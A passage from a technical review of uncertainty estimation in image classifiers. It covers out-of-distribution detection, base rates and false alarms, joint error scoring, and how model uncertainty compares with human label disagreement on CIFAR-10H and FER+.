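The ratio does not depend on the labels or the loss. Suppose a hospital keeps its X-rays but retrains the classifier to predict the patient's age group instead of pneumonia. This changes which X-rays have high epistemic uncertainty, but the best detector of X-rays from elsewhere stays the same.

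Conversely, the best detector can change while the classifier stays the same. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar ones follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. The ratio is

$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}=e^{2x-2},$$

which rises with $x$. The best detector therefore ranks an input at $-3$ as more familiar than one at 0, although the training data contain almost nothing near $-3$. If the other source had a mean of $-2$ instead, the whole order would reverse. The model and its training data would be the same in both cases, so no measure of the model's ignorance could match both orders.

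In this example, a detector that flags inputs with a low training density, meaning those far from 0 in either direction, has an AUROC of 0.855, while the ratio has an AUROC of 0.921. Li and colleagues point out that deliberately fitting the training data badly can improve the density-based detector. If its model of the training data has a mean far below zero, the inputs farthest from that mean are those with the largest $x$, so the detector ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio.

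They found the same effect with a density model of an ImageNet network's internal features. Detection of new classes improved steadily as they made the model fit the familiar images worse. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) likewise rejects the assumption that unfamiliar data must have a low density, and argues that the principled score is the ratio between the densities of two data sets.

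Paplhám and colleagues compared the ratio with the best scores for other tasks in a simulated regression problem where every quantity is known. One region of the inputs has a rapidly oscillating true function and little noise, another has very few training examples, and a third has a lot of noise. They used the best score for each task to reject 20% of the inputs. With the score for selective risk, the rejected inputs were in the noisy region. With the score for regret, they were where the model's predictions were wrong, and with the score for detection, they were where training data were scarce. Since this problem has no estimation error, the result shows that even a perfect estimate of regret would not have scored best on the detection test.

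### Uncertain about the label, or unfamiliar?

The density ratio describes an ideal detector that nobody can compute on real images. Li and colleagues studied how detectors based on real classifiers fail. They argue that an uncertainty score measures doubt about which known label to assign, not doubt about whether the input belongs to the training distribution.

Familiar inputs can be ambiguous. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many photographs contain several objects, and human annotators had already identified those that deserve more than one label. A network should assign high uncertainty to a picture that shows both a desk and a lamp. Li and colleagues took such images from ImageNet and tried to use uncertainty scores to separate them from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes outside the usual thousand. With each of five networks, the AUROC was only about 0.6.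 An accurate measure of label uncertainty has to separate the two sets poorly, because it should also give the ambiguous ImageNet images high uncertainty.

Networks can also make confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell CIFAR-10 cars from trucks and then gave it dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks, with almost the same confidence as it had on real trucks. Large networks do this too. ImageNet networks were so confident about pictures of striped patterns that no score based on their outputs did much better than chance at separating these pictures from ImageNet photographs.

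These are selected cases, but the averages are not much better. Li and colleagues tested 14 pretrained networks on three collections of unfamiliar images, setting each threshold to accept 95% of ImageNet images. When the score was the largest predicted probability, an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images also passed. With each of the three other scores they tried, including entropy, the average was above 60%.

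The reported figure is even higher for text. A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of the examples from SNLI, a data set of sentences taken from image captions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because SNLI involves the same task with the same three labels. The model may have classified many of these examples correctly, in which case its confidence was justified.

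Li and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of test images correctly, but when they added dogs, the AUROC for detecting them was 0.537, barely better than chance. They scored images by Mahalanobis distance, which is not an uncertainty measure. It gives the distance between an input and the nearest class in the network's last hidden layer, adjusted for how widely the training examples spread in each direction. The training task did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so it represented dogs similarly to cats.

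The result also matters for uncertainty measures, because a network computes its label probabilities from the same hidden layer. If a dog and a cat have the same features there, they get the same probabilities, and therefore the same score on any measure based on those probabilities. An ensemble can avoid this only if its networks learn different features.

To test how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector would have. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 percentage points below perfect, and practical detectors did worse still. Their description of this shortfall as irreducible is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might extract more information from the same features.

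An obvious fix is to include some unfamiliar inputs in training. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class, "other", that contained cups and skyscrapers. It then correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. The density ratio would predict this, because a network learns little about one source of unfamiliar inputs from examples of another.

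A related method, outlier exposure, trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known labels when given unfamiliar images. It improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes with a changed appearance. A method can therefore rank higher on detection while making its predictor less useful.

### Does epistemic uncertainty vanish with more data?

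Most of these experiments used the label probabilities of a single network, so a defender of the test could object that the scores measure total uncertainty and that a proper epistemic measure would do better. Li and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that even a perfect epistemic measure would eventually fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. As the number of familiar training examples grows without limit, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its parameters, and its epistemic uncertainty falls to zero on every input, even though the density ratio still separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

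They illustrated this with a network that classifies airplanes, dogs and trucks. They kept its features fixed and applied a Laplace approximation to the last layer. This approximation represents uncertainty about the layer's weights as a normal distribution around their best values. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and detection became worse, until it was almost as poor as with a single fixed set of weights.

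The argument assumes that familiar data determine the model's predictions for unfamiliar inputs. This is true of a final linear layer, because it applies the same weights to every input. It is false in Young's hidden-bit case, where familiar examples never lower the epistemic score for the missing type of input. Whether the score vanishes depends on the model's assumptions about how familiar and unfamiliar inputs are related. The thought experiment therefore shows that epistemic uncertainty can vanish on unfamiliar inputs, but not that it always does.

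Li and colleagues extend their conclusion to ensembles, but they tested only the Laplace approximation. Young's finding that disagreement between an ensemble's networks can vanish while real uncertainty remains gives the extension some support. This loss of disagreement would be a defect in the ensemble as an estimator of epistemic uncertainty, and a detection test could reveal it. With the final linear layer, in contrast, the falling score may accurately reflect the model's uncertainty.

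### Which epistemic measure detects best

Hofman and colleagues obtained a more favourable result for epistemic measures. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and represented uncertainty with an ensemble of five networks, MC-dropout or a last-layer Laplace approximation. They computed the epistemic measure for log loss (mutual information), Brier loss and 0/1 loss, and used each to detect 10,000 images from another source. The table gives the AUROC averaged over three runs.

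| Other source | Representation | Log | Brier | 0/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.808 |
| Places365 | Dropout | 0.837 | 0.828 | 0.714 |
| Places365 | Ensemble | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| Places365 | Laplace | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.825 |
| SVHN | Dropout | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.701 |
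| SVHN | Ensemble | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| SVHN | Laplace | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.826 |

Mutual information did best in every row, but its lead over the Brier version was only 0.004 to 0.013. The smallest lead, on SVHN with an ensemble, was within the variation between runs.

The 0/1 version was clearly worse, and ties explain much of this. Suppose all the networks predict the same label on 90% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones, which makes the measure zero on those inputs. Then 45% of all pairs are tied at zero, and each tie counts as half. Another 5% are in the wrong order, because the familiar input has a positive score and the unfamiliar one has a score of zero. Even if all the remaining pairs are in the right order, the AUROC is only 0.725. The 0/1 version did best in active learning, where Hofman and colleagues found it useful that the measure ignores confidence.

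Mutual information again performed best with networks trained on ImageNet, sometimes by a wide margin. With dropout, it separated house numbers from ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.857 for the 0/1 version and 0.580 for the Brier version. Hofman and colleagues suggest that log loss helps because it penalises overconfident predictions.

The experiment compares epistemic measures only with one another, so it does not show that isolating epistemic uncertainty helps detection. Li and colleagues report that the largest predicted probability, which is computed without a second-order distribution, is highly competitive on the standard benchmarks. If a score with no epistemic component can do well on this test, a high AUROC is weak evidence that a measure has captured epistemic uncertainty.

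The two sets of results also don't conflict. An AUROC of 0.86 still means that 14% of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images are ranked in the wrong order, and these pairs can include many ambiguous familiar images and unfamiliar ones that the model confidently misreads. Hofman and colleagues cite Li and colleagues and add that the choice of unfamiliar examples partly defines the task, so the AUROC reflects the kind of shift chosen as well as the quality of the measure. They read their result as evidence that mutual information is especially sensitive to the kinds of unfamiliarity in these benchmarks, not that it is the best detector everywhere.

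### Few unfamiliar inputs, many false alarms

The AUROC compares one familiar input with one unfamiliar input at a time, so it does not depend on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in the test set. A hospital that acts on the alarms also needs to know what fraction of them are correct, which changes with that proportion.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar X-rays and wrongly flags 30% of familiar ones, and 1% of the hospital's X-rays are unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 X-rays:

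| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 9,900 | 2,970 |
| All | 10,000 | 3,065 |

Only 95 of the 3,065 alarms are right, or about 3%. On a test set with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar X-rays, the same detector would be right in 76% of its alarms. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is unfamiliar, and the detector flags a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of the familiar ones, the share of correct alarms is

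$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

For half the alarms to be right at $\pi=0.01$ and $t=0.95$, the detector could flag no more than about 1% of familiar X-rays.

A low base rate raises the threshold for flagging an X-ray but does not change which order is best. If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the hospital should flag an X-ray only when it is more likely to be unfamiliar than familiar. The density ratio must then exceed 99 at a base rate of 1%, compared with 1 on a balanced test set.

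The false-alarm rate may also change after the hospital chooses a threshold. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that a single threshold usually produces different false-alarm rates for different classes, so the overall rate changes when the mix of classes changes. In the example, a rise of one percentage point would add 99 false alarms, about as many as there are unfamiliar X-rays.

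Many papers report the "false-positive rate at 95%", but they differ in which inputs they count as positive, as *No True State-of-the-Art?* notes, so the same rate can describe different detectors. If unfamiliar inputs are positive, a rate of 30% means that the detector, like the one above, flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 30% of familiar ones. If familiar inputs are positive, as in the results of Li and colleagues and of Diers and Pigorsch, it means that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and wrongly accepts 30% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, about 12% of the second detector's alarms would be right, compared with 3% of the first's.

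Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is much more common than the other. They also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of positive inputs caught. Unlike the AUROC, this area depends on the base rate, but the base rate is that of the test set, so a value from a balanced benchmark is still a poor guide to how well a detector would work in a hospital where unfamiliar X-rays are rare.

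### Scoring errors and unfamiliar inputs together

Flagging a familiar X-ray can still be useful, because the classifier may have been about to misread it. And a detector that flags every unfamiliar input can still miss most of the classifier's errors. If the classifier misreads 5% of the 9,900 familiar X-rays and all 100 unfamiliar ones, it makes 595 errors, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would prevent only 100 of them.

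*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) examines the gap between detecting unfamiliar images and detecting errors. It simulates a perfect detector, which uses the known source of each image to reject the unfamiliar ones, for two kinds of network and 27 unfamiliar data sets. The detector did not catch errors on familiar images. Every rejection prevented an error when the unfamiliar images showed new classes, but many of the rejected predictions were correct under other kinds of shift.

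The proposed fix is to test the system on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and require it to accept only correct predictions. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jaeger and colleagues called in 2023 for a single evaluation covering all sources of error, after finding that better detection of unfamiliar inputs does not necessarily mean better detection of failures.

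Chow's rule shows which score is best for this task. Assume that unfamiliar inputs belong to new classes, so that accepting one always costs 1, and let $T(x)$ be the expected 0/1 loss on input $x$ if it is familiar. The expected loss on the mixture is then

$$\frac{r(x)+T(x)}{r(x)+1},\qquad r(x)=\frac{\pi\,p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{id}}(x)},$$

where $r(x)$ gives the odds that the input is unfamiliar. The best score therefore combines the density ratio with total uncertainty. This fits the remark by Paplhám and colleagues that the optimal score changes when detection is joined to the classifier's own task. It also means that joint scoring does not test an epistemic measure in isolation, and an ambiguous familiar image with a high score now counts in the measure's favour.

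Unlike the AUROC, the joint result depends on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose X-ray A is ten times as common in the other source as in the training data, and has a 0.02 chance of error if it is familiar. X-ray B never occurs in the other source and has a 0.4 chance of error. If half the inputs are unfamiliar, the expected loss is 0.91 for A and 0.40 for B, so the system should reject A first. If only 1% are unfamiliar, the expected loss for A falls to 0.11, and the system should reject B first.

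Earlier work on selective classification with out-of-distribution data combined several signals into one score. Li, Sha and colleagues instead use separate scores for unfamiliarity and errors, each with its own threshold. The system accepts an input only if it passes both. They also define two "double-scoring" metrics.

DS-F1 combines precision, the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly classified, with recall, the share of all familiar inputs that are accepted and correctly classified. Suppose a test has 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar inputs, and the system accepts 80 familiar inputs, 70 of them correctly classified, and 20 unfamiliar ones. Precision and recall are both 70/100, so their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.7. DS-F1 is the highest F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves.

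DS-AURC extends the area under the risk–coverage curve. Coverage here is the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts, which is 0.8 in the example. Every accepted unfamiliar input counts as an error, so the selective risk in the example is 30/100. Several pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so the metric takes the lowest risk at each coverage and averages these risks over all coverages. A lower score is better.

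Li, Sha and colleagues tested these metrics on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, always using the largest predicted probability as the error score. The table compares the result from that score alone with the best result they got by adding a second score for unfamiliarity.

| Familiar source | Shift | Largest probability alone (AURC) | Best pair (DS-AURC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.203 | 0.196 |
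| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.368 | 0.313 |
| ImageNet | Near | 0.241 | 0.226 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.098 | 0.077 |

The second score helped considerably on far shifts but only a little on near ones. A score that performs poorly alone can still be useful as a second score. The best second score for CIFAR-100 on far shifts had an area of 0.549 by itself, much worse than the largest probability.

Part of the improvement comes from how the metrics work. They choose the best thresholds on the test set itself, and a second threshold can always be set so low that it rejects nothing, so adding a score can never make the result worse. Li, Sha and colleagues therefore also ran a fairer test, choosing thresholds on a mixture of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images and applying them to a mixture of CIFAR-100 images and handwritten digits. The pair of scores achieved an F1 of 26.0 out of 100, against 24.4 and 24.9 for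 the two scores separately. This advantage was small compared with the drop in F1 from choosing thresholds on the wrong kind of unfamiliar input, since the same pair reached 31.9 when thresholds were chosen on the test mixture.

The proportion of unfamiliar inputs is another benchmark design choice that may not match conditions in practice. One of the near-shift collections for ImageNet contains 49,000 images, about as many as ImageNet's own test set, so about half the inputs are unfamiliar when the two are combined. A score that performs well on that mixture may be the wrong one for a hospital where 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, as X-rays A and B illustrate.

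## Human disagreement over labels as a reference for uncertainty

The third proxy test, after rejection curves and out-of-distribution detection, compares an uncertainty score with how much people disagree about an input's label. If six of ten radiologists see pneumonia in an X-ray and four do not, the X-ray is probably ambiguous, and one might expect a good uncertainty measure to give it a high score. The test requires many labels for each input, which few data sets have.

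### CIFAR-10H and FER+

The best-known dataset of such labels is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) describe in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They asked 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to label the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10. Each person labelled 200 photographs by clicking one of ten class names, as quickly and accurately as possible but without a time limit. They also mixed in easily recognised photographs as attention checks and removed the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of them right. That left 511,400 labels, about 51 per photograph. The photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels, which is useful for studying disagreement because people rarely disagree about sharp pictures of distinct objects.

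*Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes FER+, a dataset of about 36,000 small greyscale pictures of faces, each labelled by ten crowd workers. Each worker chose one of eight expressions: neutral, happiness, surprise, sadness, anger, disgust, fear or contempt. Barsoum and colleagues had first tried to stop collecting labels for a picture once two workers agreed, but the results were poor. To see how many workers each picture needs, they treated the majority label from all ten as correct. The majority label from three workers matched it on only 46% of faces, from five on about 67%, and from seven on more than 80%.

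The annotator distribution is the share of labellers who chose each label. Researchers usually summarise it by its entropy, called the vote entropy, which is zero if everyone agrees. Many divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of labels, so that 1 means an even split over all the labels.

### Two uses of the votes

Researchers use the votes in two ways. The first is to correlate a model's uncertainty score with the vote entropy across inputs. This assumes only that people tend to disagree more about ambiguous inputs than about clear ones.

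In the second, they treat the vote shares as the true outcome distribution $p^*$. This is far more powerful, because single labels don't reveal $p^*$, and knowing it gives the true aleatoric uncertainty and even the regret. Peterson and colleagues argue that human votes are the natural estimate of a photograph's label probabilities, because nobody can draw fresh labels for it from nature. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), which tests models on questions about chest X-rays, likewise takes a label's share of the vote as its probability of being true, and lists this as its primary assumption.

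Treating the share of annotators who choose a label as the probability that the label is correct is a strong assumption. For example, six of ten radiologists might see pneumonia in an X-ray when 95% of patients with such X-rays have it. The entropy of the votes could still correctly rank that X-ray as harder than most, but 0.6 would be the wrong probability of pneumonia.

### Where people divide and models agree

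Singh and Pakrashi (2026) ran the most detailed correlation study, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* They fine-tuned eight pretrained networks from three families on each data set, using the original single labels for CIFAR-10 and the majority vote for FER+. They compared several model scores with the vote entropy on the test images.

For single networks, the rank correlation between the uncertainty score and vote entropy was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+, whether the score was the negated largest predicted probability or the entropy of the prediction. Using all eight networks helped only a little, with the average of their entropies reaching 0.36 on CIFAR-10H and 0.57 on FER+.

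Singh and Pakrashi also sorted the images by whether the people were unanimous and whether the eight networks predicted the same label:

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People agree, models agree | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| People divide, models agree | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| People agree, models differ | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| People divide, models differ | 13.9% | 38.5% |

The second row worries them most. On half of the CIFAR-10H photographs, people disagreed about the label but the networks all agreed, so no rule based on disagreement between the networks could flag those photographs for review. They conclude that users should not assume that model uncertainty is trustworthy in high-stakes decisions.

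Studies have repeatedly found only weak correlations between model uncertainty and human disagreement. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) tested six methods, including ensembles and MC-dropout. The best linear correlation was 0.24 on CIFAR-10H and 0.35 on ImageNet-16H, a set of ImageNet photographs with added noise. On a third dataset, with only a few labels per photograph, it was practically zero.

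### One dissent among fifty-one

People disagreed about 5,044 CIFAR-10H photographs on which the networks agreed, and the networks' shared answer was wrong on only 8 of them. A classifier that is right on 99.8% of a group of photographs should be confident about them. If its scores had followed the human votes, it would have sent thousands of correct predictions to a reviewer.

"People divide" is also a very low bar with this many labellers, because one dissenting vote out of 51 is enough. Suppose a photograph is perfectly clear but each labeller clicks the wrong name 1% of the time. The chance of at least one dissent is

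$$1-0.99^{51}\approx 0.40.$$

About 50 people labelled each photograph in CIFAR-10H, so even rare slips can look like disagreement. If each person accidentally mislabelled 1% of clear photographs, about 40% of those photographs would have at least one dissenting label. At 2%, the figure would rise to 64%, which is the share of all CIFAR-10H photographs with any dissent. The attention checks would not have prevented this, since they removed only people who missed more than a quarter of the obvious photographs.

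Slips cannot explain all the disagreement, however. If every photograph were clear and people slipped 2% of the time, the average normalised vote entropy would be about 0.04. Singh and Pakrashi report 0.075, so some photographs must divide people far more than slips would. They also note that most photographs with some disagreement fall well below that average. One dissenting vote among 51 gives an entropy of 0.04 and two give 0.07 or more, so a single dissenting vote is probably most common.

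Slips affect the correlations too. Suppose 10% of the photographs in a collection divide people strongly and the other 90% are clear, with a slip rate of 1% among 51 labellers. A network's score ranks every divided photograph above every clear one and orders the clear ones arbitrarily, so it detects ambiguity perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But its rank correlation with vote entropy is only about 0.30, because most pairs of photographs are either tied in vote entropy, with both votes unanimous, or ordered by chance slips. If 20% of the photographs divided people, the correlation would be 0.51.

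A correlation of 0.3 can therefore come from a very good score or a poor one. The calculation also suggests that the correlations are higher on FER+ partly because more of its images are really ambiguous. Singh and Pakrashi attribute the higher correlations to the FER+ networks having learned from majority votes.

Their data contain some evidence that the networks' confidence does follow human agreement. When they kept only the CIFAR-10H photographs on which the networks' average confidence exceeded 0.95, 84% remained, and the human votes on these had a mean entropy of 0.057. They stress that this entropy is far above the networks' own disagreement. But the mean over all the photographs is 0.075, so the rejected ones must average about 0.17, three times as much as the retained ones.

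Singh and Pakrashi argue that misaligned uncertainty on a correct prediction is harmless only when the true label is known. In deployment, nobody has the true labels yet, and the uncertainty score helps decide which predictions a person will check.

That is a fair description of deployment, but the inference from CIFAR-10H still fails. The known test labels show that the networks were almost never wrong when they agreed. Agreement will remain strong evidence of a right answer if the deployment images resemble the test images. Otherwise, the error rate may be much higher, and neither the test labels nor the votes can show by how much.

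FER+ gives the worry more support. The networks agreed on 1,195 of the faces that divided people, and their answer differed from the human majority vote on 103 of these (8.6%). If labellers slipped 1% of the time, only about 10% of faces with ten labellers would have a dissenting label, but 72% of the test faces have one, so most of this disagreement must have other causes. Agreement between the networks was still informative, because on the faces where both people and networks divided, most of the networks missed the majority label 36% of the time.

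### Ten votes can hide a split

With few labellers, the opposite mistake becomes common. Suppose 90% of all possible labellers would call a face "fear" and 10% would call it "surprise". Ten labellers would all say "fear" with probability $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$, so about 35% of such faces would look unanimous. The table shows how the number of labellers affects the results for a nearly unanimous input and for one with a real minority.

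| True split | Labellers | Inputs that look unanimous | Average vote entropy (bits) | True entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99/1 | 10 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 99/1 | 51 | 60% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 90/10 | 10 | 35% | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 90/10 | 51 | 0.5% | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The share of "divided" inputs thus depends on how many people labelled each one. FER+ would have had even more divided faces with 51 labellers per image, and CIFAR-10H far fewer divided photographs with ten.

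On average, vote entropy underestimates the true entropy at any sample size. Entropy is a concave function, so random errors in the vote shares lower it more than they raise it. With two labels and $n$ votes, the shortfall is roughly $0.72/n$ bits. This matters most when researchers treat the votes as the true distribution. A model that reported the correct probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for these faces would seem to overestimate the aleatoric uncertainty by almost a quarter if the reference came from ten votes.

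Counting disagreeing pairs avoids the bias. The probability that two random labellers give different answers is $1-\sum_y p^*(y)^2$, which is the aleatoric uncertainty under Brier loss. It equals 0.18 for the 90/10 split. The share of disagreeing pairs among the votes is an unbiased estimate of this probability, even with only two votes, though two votes on a single input give a very noisy estimate.

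### Why people disagree

More labellers would remove the sampling error, but the remaining disagreement could still have several causes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates differences in which label labellers believe is right from differences in how reliably they express that belief. A misclick is an example of the second and gives no information about the input.

Carelessness may explain some of the disagreement. Barsoum and colleagues point out that crowd workers earn little and gain more from finishing many tasks than from labelling well. But careless workers should choose labels at random, and much of the observed disagreement has a pattern. In Singh and Pakrashi's data, the second most popular label tends to be a related one, such as "horse" for a deer, "dog" for a cat or "neutral" for a sad face.

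Zhou, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022) also found evidence, in *On the Ramifications of Human Label Uncertainty*, that human errors differ from random ones. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 photographs with clean labels, with human errors, or with synthetic errors at the same rate, and tested it on distorted photographs. Accuracy was 75% with clean labels, 64% with human errors and 53% with synthetic ones. Human errors may have done less damage because a person's wrong label is often nearly right.

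The same paper attributes disagreement to images that are hard to make out, and uses an automatic measure of image quality to choose which training photographs should receive several labels. This explanation is plausible for tiny photographs, but the paper does not directly check whether low-quality photographs cause disagreement. It also acknowledges that its method ignores ambiguity in the categories themselves.

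People may disagree over labels because the categories are vague or overlap. For example, a face can be happy and surprised at once. The FER+ workers had to choose the dominant expression, so Barsoum and colleagues did not expect the votes to reflect the mix of emotions in a picture. Instructions on how to label mixed expressions might settle such cases, but a sharper picture would not.

Careful people can also judge the same face or sentence differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), whom Singh and Pakrashi cite, studied people's judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement often persisted as they collected more ratings and varied how much context people saw, which is hard to explain by carelessness.

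A second language task gives a similar result. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses restaurant reviews in which several people labelled what each review conveys about topics such as the food. The model's aleatoric score had a correlation of 0.785 with the labellers' disagreement when it was trained on that disagreement, and 0.523 when it was not. Random slips cannot be predicted from a text, so a large part of the disagreement must depend on the reviews themselves. Only the lower figure resembles an independent test, because the higher one comes from a score trained to predict the reference.

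An uncertainty measure should treat the causes of disagreement differently. It should ignore labelling slips but respond to a blurred image. Where people differ in judgement, there may be no single right label, and the distribution of opinions may be what the model should predict.

Votes can also fail to show how unsure labellers are. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that labellers have to give one discrete label even when the true label is a distribution, so variation in the labels may not match the variation researchers want to measure. If ten people each feel 60% sure that a face shows fear, all ten will click "fear", and the vote entropy will be zero.

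### People and models have different information

Even with unlimited votes and no labeling mistakes, the votes would describe what people say when they see the input. The variation in those votes may or may not match the randomness in the model's target, depending on what the model is supposed to predict.

The FER+ labels are people's answers. No other record exists of what the face expresses, and the task is close to predicting what a random person would say, so the vote distribution is a reasonable candidate for $p^*$. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 instead learn to predict labels that the data set's creators assigned. Such a network can be right to give "deer" a probability of 0.99 even if one labeller in ten would click "horse", because the 0.99 refers to the assigned label and the one in ten refers to a labeller's answer.

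Human labelers and networks also differ in the information they use. A person who glances at an X-ray may miss some of what it shows. If a network can detect a faint texture that settles the diagnosis, its aleatoric uncertainty is close to zero even where radiologists are evenly split. Conversely, radiologists who have read the patient's history may all agree on an X-ray that is ambiguous to a network with only the image.

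Labellers may also disagree because some of them lack knowledge. A labeller who has rarely seen a deer may confuse it with a horse, which reflects the labeller's epistemic uncertainty. Mendes and colleagues assume that this is rare for everyday objects, but acknowledge that vote entropy measures total human uncertainty and cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

Human votes on synthetic images can differ considerably from a distribution fixed in advance. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) collected new human labels for images that a model-based method had generated to be ambiguous. People disagreed on 80.5% of them, as intended, but on about a third the most common human label differed from the original label. A network that learned the intended distribution perfectly would therefore score badly against the human votes.

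*Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh, 2023) compared one uncertainty score with two references. The score's rank correlation with the entropy of human votes on CIFAR-10H was 0.29. The researchers also cropped photographs at random to between 25% and 100% of their size, which removes a known amount of information, and the score's correlation with the amount of cropping was 0.68. This comparison favours cropping, because they had used the cropping result on other photographs to decide when to stop training. Still, the score responded clearly when they made the input more ambiguous, even though its correlation with the votes looks weak.

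The votes are still useful. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, found that votes are much more divided on CIFAR-10 photographs that leading classifiers get wrong than on randomly chosen ones. Peterson and colleagues found that networks trained on the full vote distribution were far less confident in their wrong answers and only slightly less confident in their right ones. In Mendes and colleagues' experiments, training on the votes raised the correlation with vote entropy from 0.22 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.34 to 0.47 on ImageNet-16H. Some of the gap between models and people therefore comes from the labels used in training.

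### Calibration with repeated labels

Correlation with vote entropy tests only whether a score ranks inputs correctly. Repeated labels can also test whether the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the uncertainty are the right size. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) develops the theory behind this second test.

Their example is a model that predicts whether a bone needs a cast and gives each of 100 X-rays a 50% probability. As with the fair coin and the coin from the bag, one label per X-ray is not enough to tell whether all 100 are ambiguous or half clearly need a cast and half clearly do not. A second label from an independent doctor separates the two cases, because the doctors will disagree on about half of the X-rays if all are ambiguous and on none if all are clear.

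In an intermediate case, where the doctors disagree on 20 of the 100 X-rays, the average aleatoric uncertainty under Brier loss is 0.2. The total uncertainty for a 50% prediction is $1-0.5^2-0.5^2=0.5$. The remaining 0.3 is epistemic, because the model fails to separate X-rays with different probabilities.

Higher-order calibration generalises this. Let $G$ be the group of all inputs that receive the same second-order prediction $Q$. The model is higher-order calibrated if $Q$ matches the actual mixture of outcome distributions in every such group. For the ambiguous X-rays, $Q$ should put all its weight on "50%". For the clear ones, it should put half its weight on "0%" and half on "100%". It follows immediately that

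$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}[H(p)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\in G}[H(p^*(x))],$$

because both sides average the same function over the same mixture. The left side is the model's aleatoric estimate, and the right side is the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over the group. The model's epistemic estimate likewise equals the spread of the true distributions within the group.

Nobody observes these label distributions directly, so Ahdritz and colleagues use $k$ independent labels per input. Ordinary calibration is the case $k=1$, and *Experts Don't Cheat* covers $k=2$. That paper describes the idea as letting the model cheat, because the model is given one expert's answer before it predicts another's. If the first answer changes its prediction, the model had not already learned the probabilities.

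Two labels per input are enough for Brier loss, because the share of pairs that disagree estimates the uncertainty, but log loss needs more. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that using $k$ labels per input adds an error of at most $|\mathcal Y|/(2\sqrt{k})$, where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible labels and the distance between two distributions is at most 2. With ten possible labels and $k=50$, the bound is 0.71. This is loose, so the experiments are more informative for CIFAR-10H.

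Their simplest method adjusts a network after ordinary training:

1. Group the inputs by the predicted label and by how confident the prediction is. For CIFAR-10H this gives 100 groups.
2. Take calibration images with $k$ votes each, and record the vote shares of every image in a group.
3. For a new image in that group, output the whole collection of recorded vote shares as the second-order distribution.

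Half of CIFAR-10H was used for calibration and the other half for testing. Each aleatoric estimate was compared with the average vote entropy in its group.

| Method | Average error of the aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|
| Single network, no adjustment | 0.501 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.308 |
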